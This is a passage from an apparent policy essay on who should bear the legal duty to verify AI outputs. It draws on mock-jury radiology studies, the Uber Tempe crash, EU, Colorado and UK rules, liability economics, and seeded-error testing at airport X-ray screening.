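| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses such findings | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for dismissing an AI's correct alarm about a bleed (73%) than for approving a clean result from an AI that had overlooked the bleed (50%). The patient had the same untreated bleed in both cases, so this difference in liability favours agreeing with the AI.

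However, the AI's agreement gave the radiologist little clear protection. The six-point difference between missing a bleed without AI and missing one along with the AI could easily be due to chance, but with about 130 people in each group, the study can't rule out a protective effect of up to about 18 points. There is much stronger evidence that contradicting a correct AI increases blame. One possible reason, raised in an interview with AJMC (2026), is that the public has unrealistically high expectations of AI.

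Telling participants about the AI's error rate clearly reduced blame in the brain case. The reductions in the lung case were smaller and could have been due to chance. If jurors know that many alarms are false, they can see why a competent radiologist might dismiss one. A radiologist's defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the error rate, and a hospital that never measured it could leave its doctors worse off in court.

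Once the AI has flagged something, the radiologist is safer going along with it, for example by reporting a possible bleed or ordering another scan. But the study did not include a radiologist who went along with a false alarm and harmed a patient through unnecessary treatment, so it does not show how much legal risk going along with the AI carries.

### Looking at the scan twice

Researchers at Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall then tested whether a different procedure would let a radiologist disagree with the AI with less legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Nature Health, March 2026), 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed. The AI had flagged the bleed, but the radiologist reported none, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May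 Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

The radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times, so participants were judging the method as well as the result. Judging the method could encourage better checking, because a second look may catch a real bleed. It could also reward radiologists for logging a second look that lasts only three seconds.

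A second look at each alarm has little legal benefit for the radiologist. Suppose losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed costs a radiologist $100,000 in reputation and lost work, on top of whatever an insurer pays. If the case reaches a jury, having looked twice lowers the chance of losing from 75% to 53%, which saves the radiologist $22,000 on average. But if one dismissed alarm in a hundred was a real bleed, and one in a hundred of those misses reaches a jury, the average saving is only $2.20 per alarm. A few minutes of a radiologist's time cost more than that. A radiologist who fears lawsuits more than the odds justify might still look twice.

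### What a written case leaves out

Unlike mock jurors, who read a summary and answer alone, a real jury hears witnesses for both sides and has to agree on a verdict. Tobia told DOTmed that many such cases would never reach a jury, and that the outcome of one that did would also depend on medical experts' testimony.

American court data suggest how large the gap between the radiology study and real trials may be. *Outcomes of Medical Malpractice Litigation Against US Physicians* (Jena, Chandra and colleagues, 2012) found that fewer than one in twenty litigated claims ended in a trial verdict and that doctors won about four-fifths of those trials. In the radiology study, 56% of participants sided against a radiologist who had worked without AI. Real trials involve different cases, however, and 56% of individual votes does not mean a 56% chance of losing, because a divided jury has to deliberate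 to reach a verdict.

The written cases are therefore better evidence about differences between conditions than about a doctor's actual chance of losing. Those differences could shrink in court if an expert explains why a radiologist reasonably dismissed the alarm, or grow if the patient's lawyer shows the jury the scan with the AI's mark on the bleed. Most lawsuits end before trial, so jurors' attitudes matter mainly through what lawyers expect juries to do. If lawyers for both sides think juries punish doctors who contradict an AI, a patient with such a case can demand a larger settlement.

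### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where accounts of operator error drew attention away from how the systems had informed and misled the people in charge.

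If Elish is right, an organisation may want a final reviewer for reasons unrelated to catching errors. A reviewer who approves 60,000 claims a month can't examine them, but each approval has the reviewer's name on it.

The best-known recent case is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made it wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted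 emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

The board found that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing failures at Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. Until a few months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each test car. A camera inside the car recorded the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings.

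The legal consequences differed sharply:

- **The company.** Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding it criminally liable.
- **The safety driver.** A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

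Vasquez alone bore the criminal blame, though several of her employer's decisions had contributed to the failure. But she had more control than Elish's term implies. She could brake and steer, and investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. A court could reasonably hold her responsible. The stronger criticism is that punishing her did nothing to correct the arrangement that made inattention likely.

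Even before the crash, Vasquez risked prison if her inattention killed someone. That threat did not keep her eyes on the road during a long and usually uneventful job. If Uber had regularly watched the recordings and spoken to drivers who looked at their phones, those drivers would have faced a smaller but far more likely consequence, and Uber could have acted before anyone died.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of a reviewer

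The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the deployer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the reviewer can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

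Neither article requires employees to test an output before approving it or penalises them for approving a wrong one. The rule for remote biometric identification comes closest to requiring an actual check. In most such uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Even under this rule, the legal duty falls on the organisations.

Under Article 99, a developer or deployer that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A self-employed professional could therefore be fined as a deployer. A claims reviewer employed by an insurer would not be, although her employer could discipline her under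 ordinary employment law. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a benefits office might face no fine.

The Act also covers less than its general language suggests. For example, its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not specifically mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

These duties do not yet apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, the duties will apply from August 2028.

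Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also identifies a problem that will remain after the delay. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but it can't easily tell whether that reviewer would recognise a bad output and overrule it. A deployer that wants to avoid a fine therefore has a stronger reason to produce training certificates than to find out how many errors its reviewers miss.

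### Why awareness of automation bias is a weak duty

Laux and Ruschemeier, the legal scholars who used the hiring example of disputed fairness, object that Article 14 requires developers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but the Act does not require anyone to reduce it. A developer might comply by putting a warning in the manual and on the screen, even if reviewers still approve wrong outputs as often as before.

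They also argue that the duty covers only some of the causes. A developer can control how the screen presents a recommendation, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles, what training she gets and whether her supervisor objects when she overrides the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to provide competent people with authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. A better warning on the screen would have done little to help the Polish job-centre clerks who worried about their supervisors' reactions.

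Enforcement is also difficult. Suppose an employer rejects a qualified applicant after a recruiter approved a low AI score. To prove that automation bias caused the error, a regulator would have to show that the score was wrong and that the recruiter would have noticed if she had relied on it less. She might have read the whole application and reached the same conclusion herself. The regulator couldn't tell from a single approval, so it would need to study many decisions, preferably including some with known errors.

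Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Developers can show they comply with the Act by following such standards, so a standard that required a test with real users would make the awareness duty more concrete. However, the research has gaps. In the hiring experiment with students, a warning about errors led people to open more pages but did not improve their choices.

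### Compensation for people harmed in the EU

People who suffer harm can also sue, and the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

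The withdrawal had a limited effect on decisions with a final reviewer, because the proposal's explanatory text excluded harm that followed from a human assessment where the AI had only provided advice. The drafters reasoned that a victim could trace such harm to a human act in the usual way. They overlooked how hard it is for a victim who may not know that an AI was involved to show that the reviewer should have caught its error. A patient whose doctor followed bad AI advice still has to prove negligence under national law.

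The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some victims to win compensation. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products sold after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't negligent. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect existed if the victim shows that it was likely.

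Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because somebody else contributed to the harm. If diagnostic software is defective and a radiologist negligently approves its output, the patient can still recover the full loss from the manufacturer. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't remove the developer's liability to the patient, which limits the reviewer's use as a crumple zone. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, depending on national law.

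The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient with a missed brain bleed could claim under it, but a rejected job applicant or someone left with an unpaid medical bill could not. A wrong AI output is not automatically a defect, because even a well-made diagnostic system makes some errors.

### Colorado presumes that a score matters

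Colorado's new law on automated decisions instead addresses when an organisation can say that a person made the decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the new law drops the old one's duty of reasonable care and its requirement for risk-management programmes. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them object.

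The law applies when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision, such as whether to hire someone. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Employers could easily have argued that a recruiter decided for herself and that the AI's score had no real effect on her decision.

The rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a system scores, ranks or recommends a person and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the person who decided:

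- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and expertise to conduct that review.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews candidates, examines their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

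This is one of the few laws that make a reviewer's time legally relevant. An employer that gives a recruiter 30 seconds for each application would struggle to show that she had time to review it. Earlier drafts left open how demanding the test would be. In August, the attorney general's office offered two alternative standards, and Byte Back (2026) judged that one would make the presumption easier to rebut than the other. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the presumption and asked the state to narrow it.

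An employer can also cite as evidence a decision that was inconsistent with the AI output. A record of such overrides does suggest that the reviewer is free to disagree, but an employer could build one by encouraging a few needless overrides each month.

An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must meet the law's duties, but the failure does not make it liable for a wrong decision. The employer must send a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days, including the AI's role in the decision. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days, without AI assistance. A wrongly rejected candidate can therefore get a person to reopen the case, which makes a missed error more likely to be found. Judging by how rarely Americans appeal denied insurance claims, many candidates will not ask for a review.

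Enforcement of these duties is limited. No part of the scheme fines the recruiter, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers generally get 60 days to correct a violation. According to Staney, a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general's office has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complains that this promise is neither binding nor defined.

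### Britain asks whether the human involvement is meaningful

British data protection law also distinguishes real review from a formality, but under that law a real review exempts the decision from the special safeguards. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have governed significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" since 5 February 2026. A decision falls into that category if no human was meaningfully involved.

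Article 22C then requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision, let them comment, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* that these duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data. An employee who approves decisions for that organisation is not the controller.

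According to the legal directory Chambers, employers can therefore either accept that a decision is automated and apply the safeguards, or make the human involvement meaningful. If an employer chooses the second option but the reviewer approves everything unread, the applicant gets neither the Article 22C safeguards nor a real review, unless the regulator or a court finds out.

The statute does not define exactly how much human involvement is enough, but its official text, *Rights of the data subject*, lets a minister specify by regulation which cases count. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, requires a reviewer to understand the basis of the output and have real authority to challenge it, so rubber-stamping is not enough. In its impact assessment for that guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were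 applying the test inconsistently.

California takes a similar approach. Zweifel-Keegan explains that its rules apply only where a company makes a significant decision without human involvement. Under them, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if she can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. In both places, a company can avoid some duties by giving a reviewer real authority, or by convincing the regulator that it has.

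In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. It argued that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. The committee also wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

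The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a new AI law that would impose due diligence duties along the whole supply chain. Its report has no legal force, and the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Whose stake the law creates

The AI Act, Colorado's rules and the UK GDPR mainly put the deployer at risk, and that risk depends more on how it organises review than on how many errors its reviewers miss. A company can lose money or legal protection because its reviewer lacked time, training or authority. But a company that provides all three may satisfy the rules even if its reviewer misses most errors, and no regulator asks what share of errors she catches. The Product Liability Directive comes closer to imposing liability for the harm itself,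 but it holds the developer liable, and only for some kinds of harm.

None of these rules directly gives an employed reviewer a reason to check. Her employer could give her one by passing its own risk on to her, but it could just as easily make her fill in a form saying she spent enough time on the review.

Older law does apply to individuals. A patient can sue a doctor, a court can sanction a lawyer, and a prosecutor can charge a safety driver. But courts apply it only after somebody has discovered the harm, and the mock-jury studies suggest that it pushes doctors towards agreeing with the AI's alarms. A radiologist who responded to that pressure would gain most by checking carefully before she dismissed an alarm. She would gain much less by searching a scan that the AI had passed as normal, even though it could contain a bleed that the AI overlooked.

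## Who should carry the duty to verify

Lawmakers could place the duty to verify on the reviewer, her employer, the developer, the people an error would hurt, or an outside auditor or insurer. Legal scholars and economists developed a general method for choosing among such parties in the case of ordinary accidents.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, Coleman called Calabresi's book the most important on tort theory (the theory of compensation for harm) in fifty years.

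Suppose a software fault makes an insurer's AI skip one page of some medical files, causing 100 wrong denials a year that cost $500 each. Reviewers could catch these errors with $400,000 worth of extra reading, the insurer could find the pattern with a $20,000 audit, and the developer could fix the fault for $5,000. If the developer has to pay for the $50,000 loss, it will fix the fault, but if the reviewers have to pay, they are better off covering the loss than doing the extra reading.

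The developer can act only if it learns about the denials. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Segal (2026) builds on their test in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, arguing that the doctor, driver or loan officer nearest the harm often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little control over the risks built into the system. He would place liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor". He identifies this party by its control over training data, design and monitoring, and by its view of results across a whole population. These features may be split between organisations. For example, a developer controls the training data, but the hospital sees what happens to the patients.

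Uncertainty about who will pay also weakens the incentive to take care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that parties that cannot tell which of them is the least-cost avoider each take too little care, because one party's care reduces the chance of liability for both. For this reason, an insurer and a developer could each leave the testing to the other. A law that names the responsible party in advance removes the uncertainty, though it may name the wrong one.

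That party also has to be able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. Suppose a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss by half a percentage point. It saves $2,500 on average, so it is worth taking. But someone with only $20,000 to lose saves $100 by taking it, and will rationally skip it. Most employed reviewers are in this position, because an AI system that handles thousands of cases can do far more harm than they could pay for.

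### What a checker needs

Whoever would have to pay for an error can prevent it only with evidence that reveals it, the skill to recognise it and the power to stop the output. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators, published a consultation report on AI in banks and insurers. The report defines meaningful oversight by people's ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Access to evidence should be considered separately, because even a skilled and motivated reviewer cannot find an error that the file does not reveal.

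At the invented insurer, no party has all four:

| | Reason to check | Evidence | Skill | Power to stop the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims reviewer** | Weak | The medical file, if she has time to open it | Enough for most claims | Yes, unless a supervisor reverses her |
| **Insurer** | Strong for wrong payments, weak for wrong denials | All files and past decisions | Can hire experts | Yes |
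| **Developer** | Weak unless a contract or a court makes it pay | Its own tests, but few results from real claims | Knows the system better than the medicine | Can change the system, but not a single claim |
| **Claimant** | Strong for wrong denials, none for wrong payments | Her own medical history, but not the full basis of the recommendation | Often needs a doctor's help | Only through an appeal |
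| **Outside auditor** | Depends on who hires and pays it | Whatever the insurer has to disclose | Can hire experts | None without a regulator's help |

An organisation can partly make up for these gaps by dividing the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one report before it does harm, a system designer might watch results across many cases and retrain the AI, and a compliance officer might enforce rules and contracts. The layers have to share what they learn, because if nobody tells the designer about an error, a radiologist can correct it every week without preventing the next one.

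### A larger stake for the reviewer

The simplest proposal is to penalise the person who approves a wrong output. She already sees the output and can stop an error before it does harm, and the proposal requires no new institution. It suits lawyers who sign briefs, because they handle few documents, can look up each citation, and face opponents who gain by finding a false one.

It suits the claims reviewer much less well, because a larger penalty would not give her time to read every file. People also find it hard to stay alert when a system rarely fails. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. After the automatic throttle malfunctioned, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, and by the time the autopilot disengaged they could not recover from the dive. Their own lives were already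 at stake, so a legal penalty could hardly have added much incentive.

A supporter of personal stakes could reply that small, frequent consequences work better than severe but unlikely ones. An employer could base part of the reviewer's pay on weekly re-checks of her work, but it would also have to drop her speed target, or she would still lose money by opening files.

Heavy personal liability also has the disadvantage that reviewers would probably want higher pay or insurance in return. Insurance that covers the whole loss and costs every reviewer the same removes most of the financial reason to check.

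### Making the deployer answer for the whole process

The deployer decides how many cases reviewers handle, what training they get and whether to use the AI at all. It can also compare thousands of decisions, and it can usually pay for more harm than an employee can.

Some financial regulators want the organisation to be responsible for the whole process. In May 2026, Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before generative AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms also wanted more emphasis on testing,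 monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. But these firms also save money if regulators require fewer human checks.

The FSB's consultation report accepts that a person might need to approve every AI output for some decisions, such as health insurance claims. It also describes ways to make approval more than a formality, such as rewarding the quality of oversight decisions and investigating reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes. These practices are not binding. According to *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026), the consultation had closed by August 2026, but the FSB had not yet published a final version.

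Two FSB case studies summarised by Freas and colleagues show why an organisation needs to decide what people should review. A midsize bank used AI to draft credit reports, but the tool extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy. A person who checks those figures finds errors often, so each check has a good chance of being useful. A large bank's AI agents monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, which is too many for people to check. The agents therefore propose new detection rules, which people review before they take effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, although that fall alone does not show how good the human review was.

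The organisation can also make a particular manager responsible. Loftus explains in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named person remains accountable for results in their area however the firm produces them. A regulator doesn't have to work out which reviewer approved the output, and the manager may be able to hire more staff or relax a speed target. But Loftus points out that it is unclear how a manager can meaningfully fulfil this responsibility when AI systems work faster than any human oversight team.

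A company's interests may still conflict with those of the people it serves. An insurer that bore the full cost of wrong payments would look for them, but it saves money on wrong denials that nobody challenges. Fines for missing training records would not change this. A regulator could instead measure how many wrong denials pass review and charge the insurer more for each one than the insurer saves by it.

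### When deployers leave verification to one another

Companies may also check too little because each pays for its own checking but receives only a small part of the benefit. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that when one deployer verifies AI outputs, it helps create precedents, tools and safety knowledge that every deployer can use. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the checking.

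In their model, a company keeps adding checking effort until the next unit costs as much as the company's share of the loss to society which that unit prevents. Suppose each unit prevents the same loss, and its cost rises in proportion to the effort already made. A company that bears a fifth of society's loss will then make a fifth of the ideal effort, and one that bears none will make none. Buyers who can't tell carefully verified work from unchecked work may also choose the cheaper product, which drives careful companies out of the market.

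Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, mandatory insurance, audit trails and secure records of how an output was produced. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was not negligent. This would give an insurer a reason to prevent its own wrong denials, but it would not compensate the insurer for developing tests that mainly help its competitors. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to treat verification tools and reliable reference data as public goods, which addresses that gap more directly. For example, a regulator could pay for a shared collection of past AI errors that insurers use to test their reviewers.

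The evidence for this free-riding is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues do not measure how much companies learn from one another's checks. A company that treats its error data as a trade secret may keep most of the benefit of its own checks.

### Liability for developers and users

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, arguing that a reviewer cannot overcome poor design. Developers can fix a fault once for all their customers, and many can pay more compensation than a doctor or a small clinic. But if the developer pays for every error, the user has less reason to look for them.

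De Chiara and colleagues model this trade-off. An expert, such as a doctor, decides whether to use an AI and then whether to check its output. If a patient is harmed, either the doctor or the developer pays, but the doctor's reputation suffers whoever pays.

Suppose a doctor reviews AI outputs, 2% of which are wrong, and a check finds 80% of the errors. Each missed error does $10,000 of harm and costs her $500 in reputation. If she is liable for the harm, a check saves her an average of $168 (1.6% × $10,500). If the developer is liable, the check saves her only $8 (1.6% × $500). A check that costs her $50 in time is therefore worthwhile for her only if she is liable.

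In De Chiara and colleagues' model, users can't see how much the developer invests in accuracy, so the developer invests only if it has to pay for errors. They find that making the user liable is better only when checking is critical. Once the AI is accurate enough to use without supervision, making the developer liable can improve its accuracy further. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

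Some of their results are less intuitive. Making the developer liable can lead a doctor to avoid the AI, because she foresees that she won't bother to check it and that an error would still damage her reputation. Better human checking can also make the AI less accurate, presumably because the developer has less reason to prevent errors that users will catch.

Obidzinski and Oytana view user liability more favourably. In their model, making the user fully liable is best if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. She will pay less for an AI that exposes her to more lawsuits, so the developer loses revenue if it sells an inaccurate one. This market pressure fails if she overestimates the AI, as many buyers may do when they see only an advertised accuracy figure. Making the developer bear part of the loss can then lead it to choose a more suitable level of accuracy and, under some conditions,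 get the user to make more effort.

Both models bear on control-accountability alignment, the principle that whoever controls a risk should be accountable for it. Control over AI errors is divided, because the developer chooses how accurate the system is and the user chooses how carefully to check its output. If one bears the whole loss, the other has little stake in preventing errors, but if they split it equally, each has only half the incentive that the full loss would give.

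Three legal designs try to preserve both incentives:

- **The developer pays only if the user checked.** De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule leaves fewer situations in which it is better to make the user liable. But a court has to establish whether she checked, and the circuit-board experiment showed how little a record of where someone looked may reveal about their attention.
- **The developer pays what the user cannot.** Obidzinski and Oytana describe work by Hay and Spier, who found that this can be the best rule when users have too little money. If a radiologist can pay $200,000 of a $1 million judgment, the developer pays the other $800,000.
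- **Both pay in full.** Obidzinski and Oytana mention a proposal by Shavell for self-driving vehicles, in which damages go to the state. If the state collects the money, two parties could each face the entire loss without the victim receiving double compensation.

These models usually treat the user as a single decision-maker, so they fit a self-employed doctor better than an insurer, where the company would be liable but an employee does the checking. Even if it were liable, the insurer would have to give that employee time and a reason to open files.

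### Giving the check to those who lose from errors

People who would be hurt by an error do not need a bonus to look for it. This can work well with opposing lawyers, who have the skill to check citations and benefit from finding an invented one. They cannot strike out the filing themselves, but they can report the error to a judge who can.

A patient with a denied claim is in a much weaker position. She may not understand why the insurer denied it, and patients rarely appeal, as the HealthCare.gov figures show. Appeals also don't correct wrong payments.

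An insurer profits from wrong denials when few patients appeal. Suppose each wrong denial saves it $500 and patients appeal one in a hundred, always successfully. The insurer then keeps $49,500 from every 100 wrong denials. A regulator would have to fine it $49,500 for each successful appeal to remove that gain. If patients appealed one wrong denial in five, a fine of $2,000 would be enough.

Better notices could raise the number of appeals. An insurer could tell the patient which document or rule led to the denial, send the same information to her doctor, and let either of them appeal with one form. The doctor has medical knowledge the patient lacks and may also be waiting for payment. Insurers might object that easy appeals would bring in many weak cases, but they could limit the cost by requesting any missing documents first and reserving full medical review for real disagreements.

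If an appeal shows that the AI misread a coverage rule, a regulator could also require the insurer to reopen every denial based on the same mistake. One patient's appeal would then help many who never appealed. But some errors are unique to one patient, and in urgent cases even a successful appeal may come too late, so appeals work better as a supplement to checking than as a replacement for it.

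### Auditors and insurers

An independent auditor can look for errors that benefit the deployer. But an auditor that depends on the deployer for its next contract has a reason to overlook them, as the Gujarat pollution auditors did until the researchers changed how auditors were hired and paid. An auditor of AI decisions would need similar independence, access to the original files and a way to settle disagreements about the right answer. Because audits usually take place after the decisions have taken effect, an auditor can more easily measure the reviewer's error rate than protect a particular claimant.

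Liability insurers have a different incentive, because they lose money when their customers make mistakes. They could charge less to a hospital whose radiologists catch more errors, or refuse to cover a hospital that never tests its radiologists. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't.

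*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) applies a similar argument to firms that promise to compensate clients for AI errors. This promise can signal that a firm's staff are good at catching errors, because a firm with skilled staff expects to pay out less often. Insurance lets a firm promise more, but if the insurer charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, the insured part of the promise costs both the same and so doesn't signal skill.

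Suppose a radiology group has $1 million of its own capital and $10 million of insurance cover. In Bauer's model, if the insurer never audits the group, the cover does not widen the range of cases in which the group's promise to pay for errors distinguishes good groups from bad ones. If an audit has a 30% chance of revealing how good the group is, the promise is as informative as one backed by about $4 million of the group's own capital, ignoring the insurer's mark-up. More cover therefore does little to identify careful firms unless insurers examine how those firms work.

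This insurance may not be available everywhere. Bauer notes that some insurers began offering large policies for AI liability in 2025 and 2026, but exclusions for generative AI began appearing in general liability policies in January 2026. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing results, but warn that skilled checkers may become concentrated in the few firms that can bear the risk.

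### Seeded errors at airport X-ray machines

An organisation can give the reviewer a stronger reason to use her authority without changing that authority. Airports have done this for more than two decades with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial if she raises the alarm, or that she missed it if she doesn't.

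The method gives the screener prompt feedback, and her supervisor can see how many artificial threats she catches. It also means she sees threats more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets in a laboratory task when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Seeded errors might therefore help people notice real ones even without a bonus or penalty, though the volunteers in the study were not trained screeners.

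Measuring one screener's skill fairly takes many images. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended combining results over time and using a large set of representative threats. They also wanted assessments to account for difficulty, since a gun seen from the side in a nearly empty bag is much easier to spot than one seen end-on among electronics.

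Good results on artificial threats do not guarantee good results on real ones. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past US airport security in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches, so not all the failures happened at the X-ray machine. But the failures show why an organisation that seeds errors also needs tests that its staff and software are not prepared for.

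Realistic planted errors would be harder for an insurer to create than for an airport. An airport can add a picture of a gun to the X-ray of any bag, but whether a denial is wrong depends on details scattered through a medical file. Past errors that appeals uncovered would make good test cases, with names and dates changed.

Sampled re-checks cover errors that nobody thought to plant, but they take much more work. An insurer that wants to see how a reviewer handles 20 AI errors in a month can plant errors in 20 claims. If the AI is wrong on 3% of claims, finding 20 natural errors would require re-checking about 667 claims, which takes 222 hours at twenty minutes each. Planted errors are therefore better for testing one reviewer, while a smaller random sample can estimate the error rate of a whole department.

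### Proof before reliance

Most of these proposals assume that human review can work if the right party has an incentive. Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found little reason for confidence in human review. He would put the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. Instead of just promising that a person will check, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. It would then submit this justification for democratic review before using the system.

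Such proof takes time, and the existing process may also produce serious mistakes. If an AI would halve the number of wrong benefit decisions, testing it for a year leaves people with the worse system in the meantime. An agency can reduce that harm by running a small trial in which people check every output.

Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

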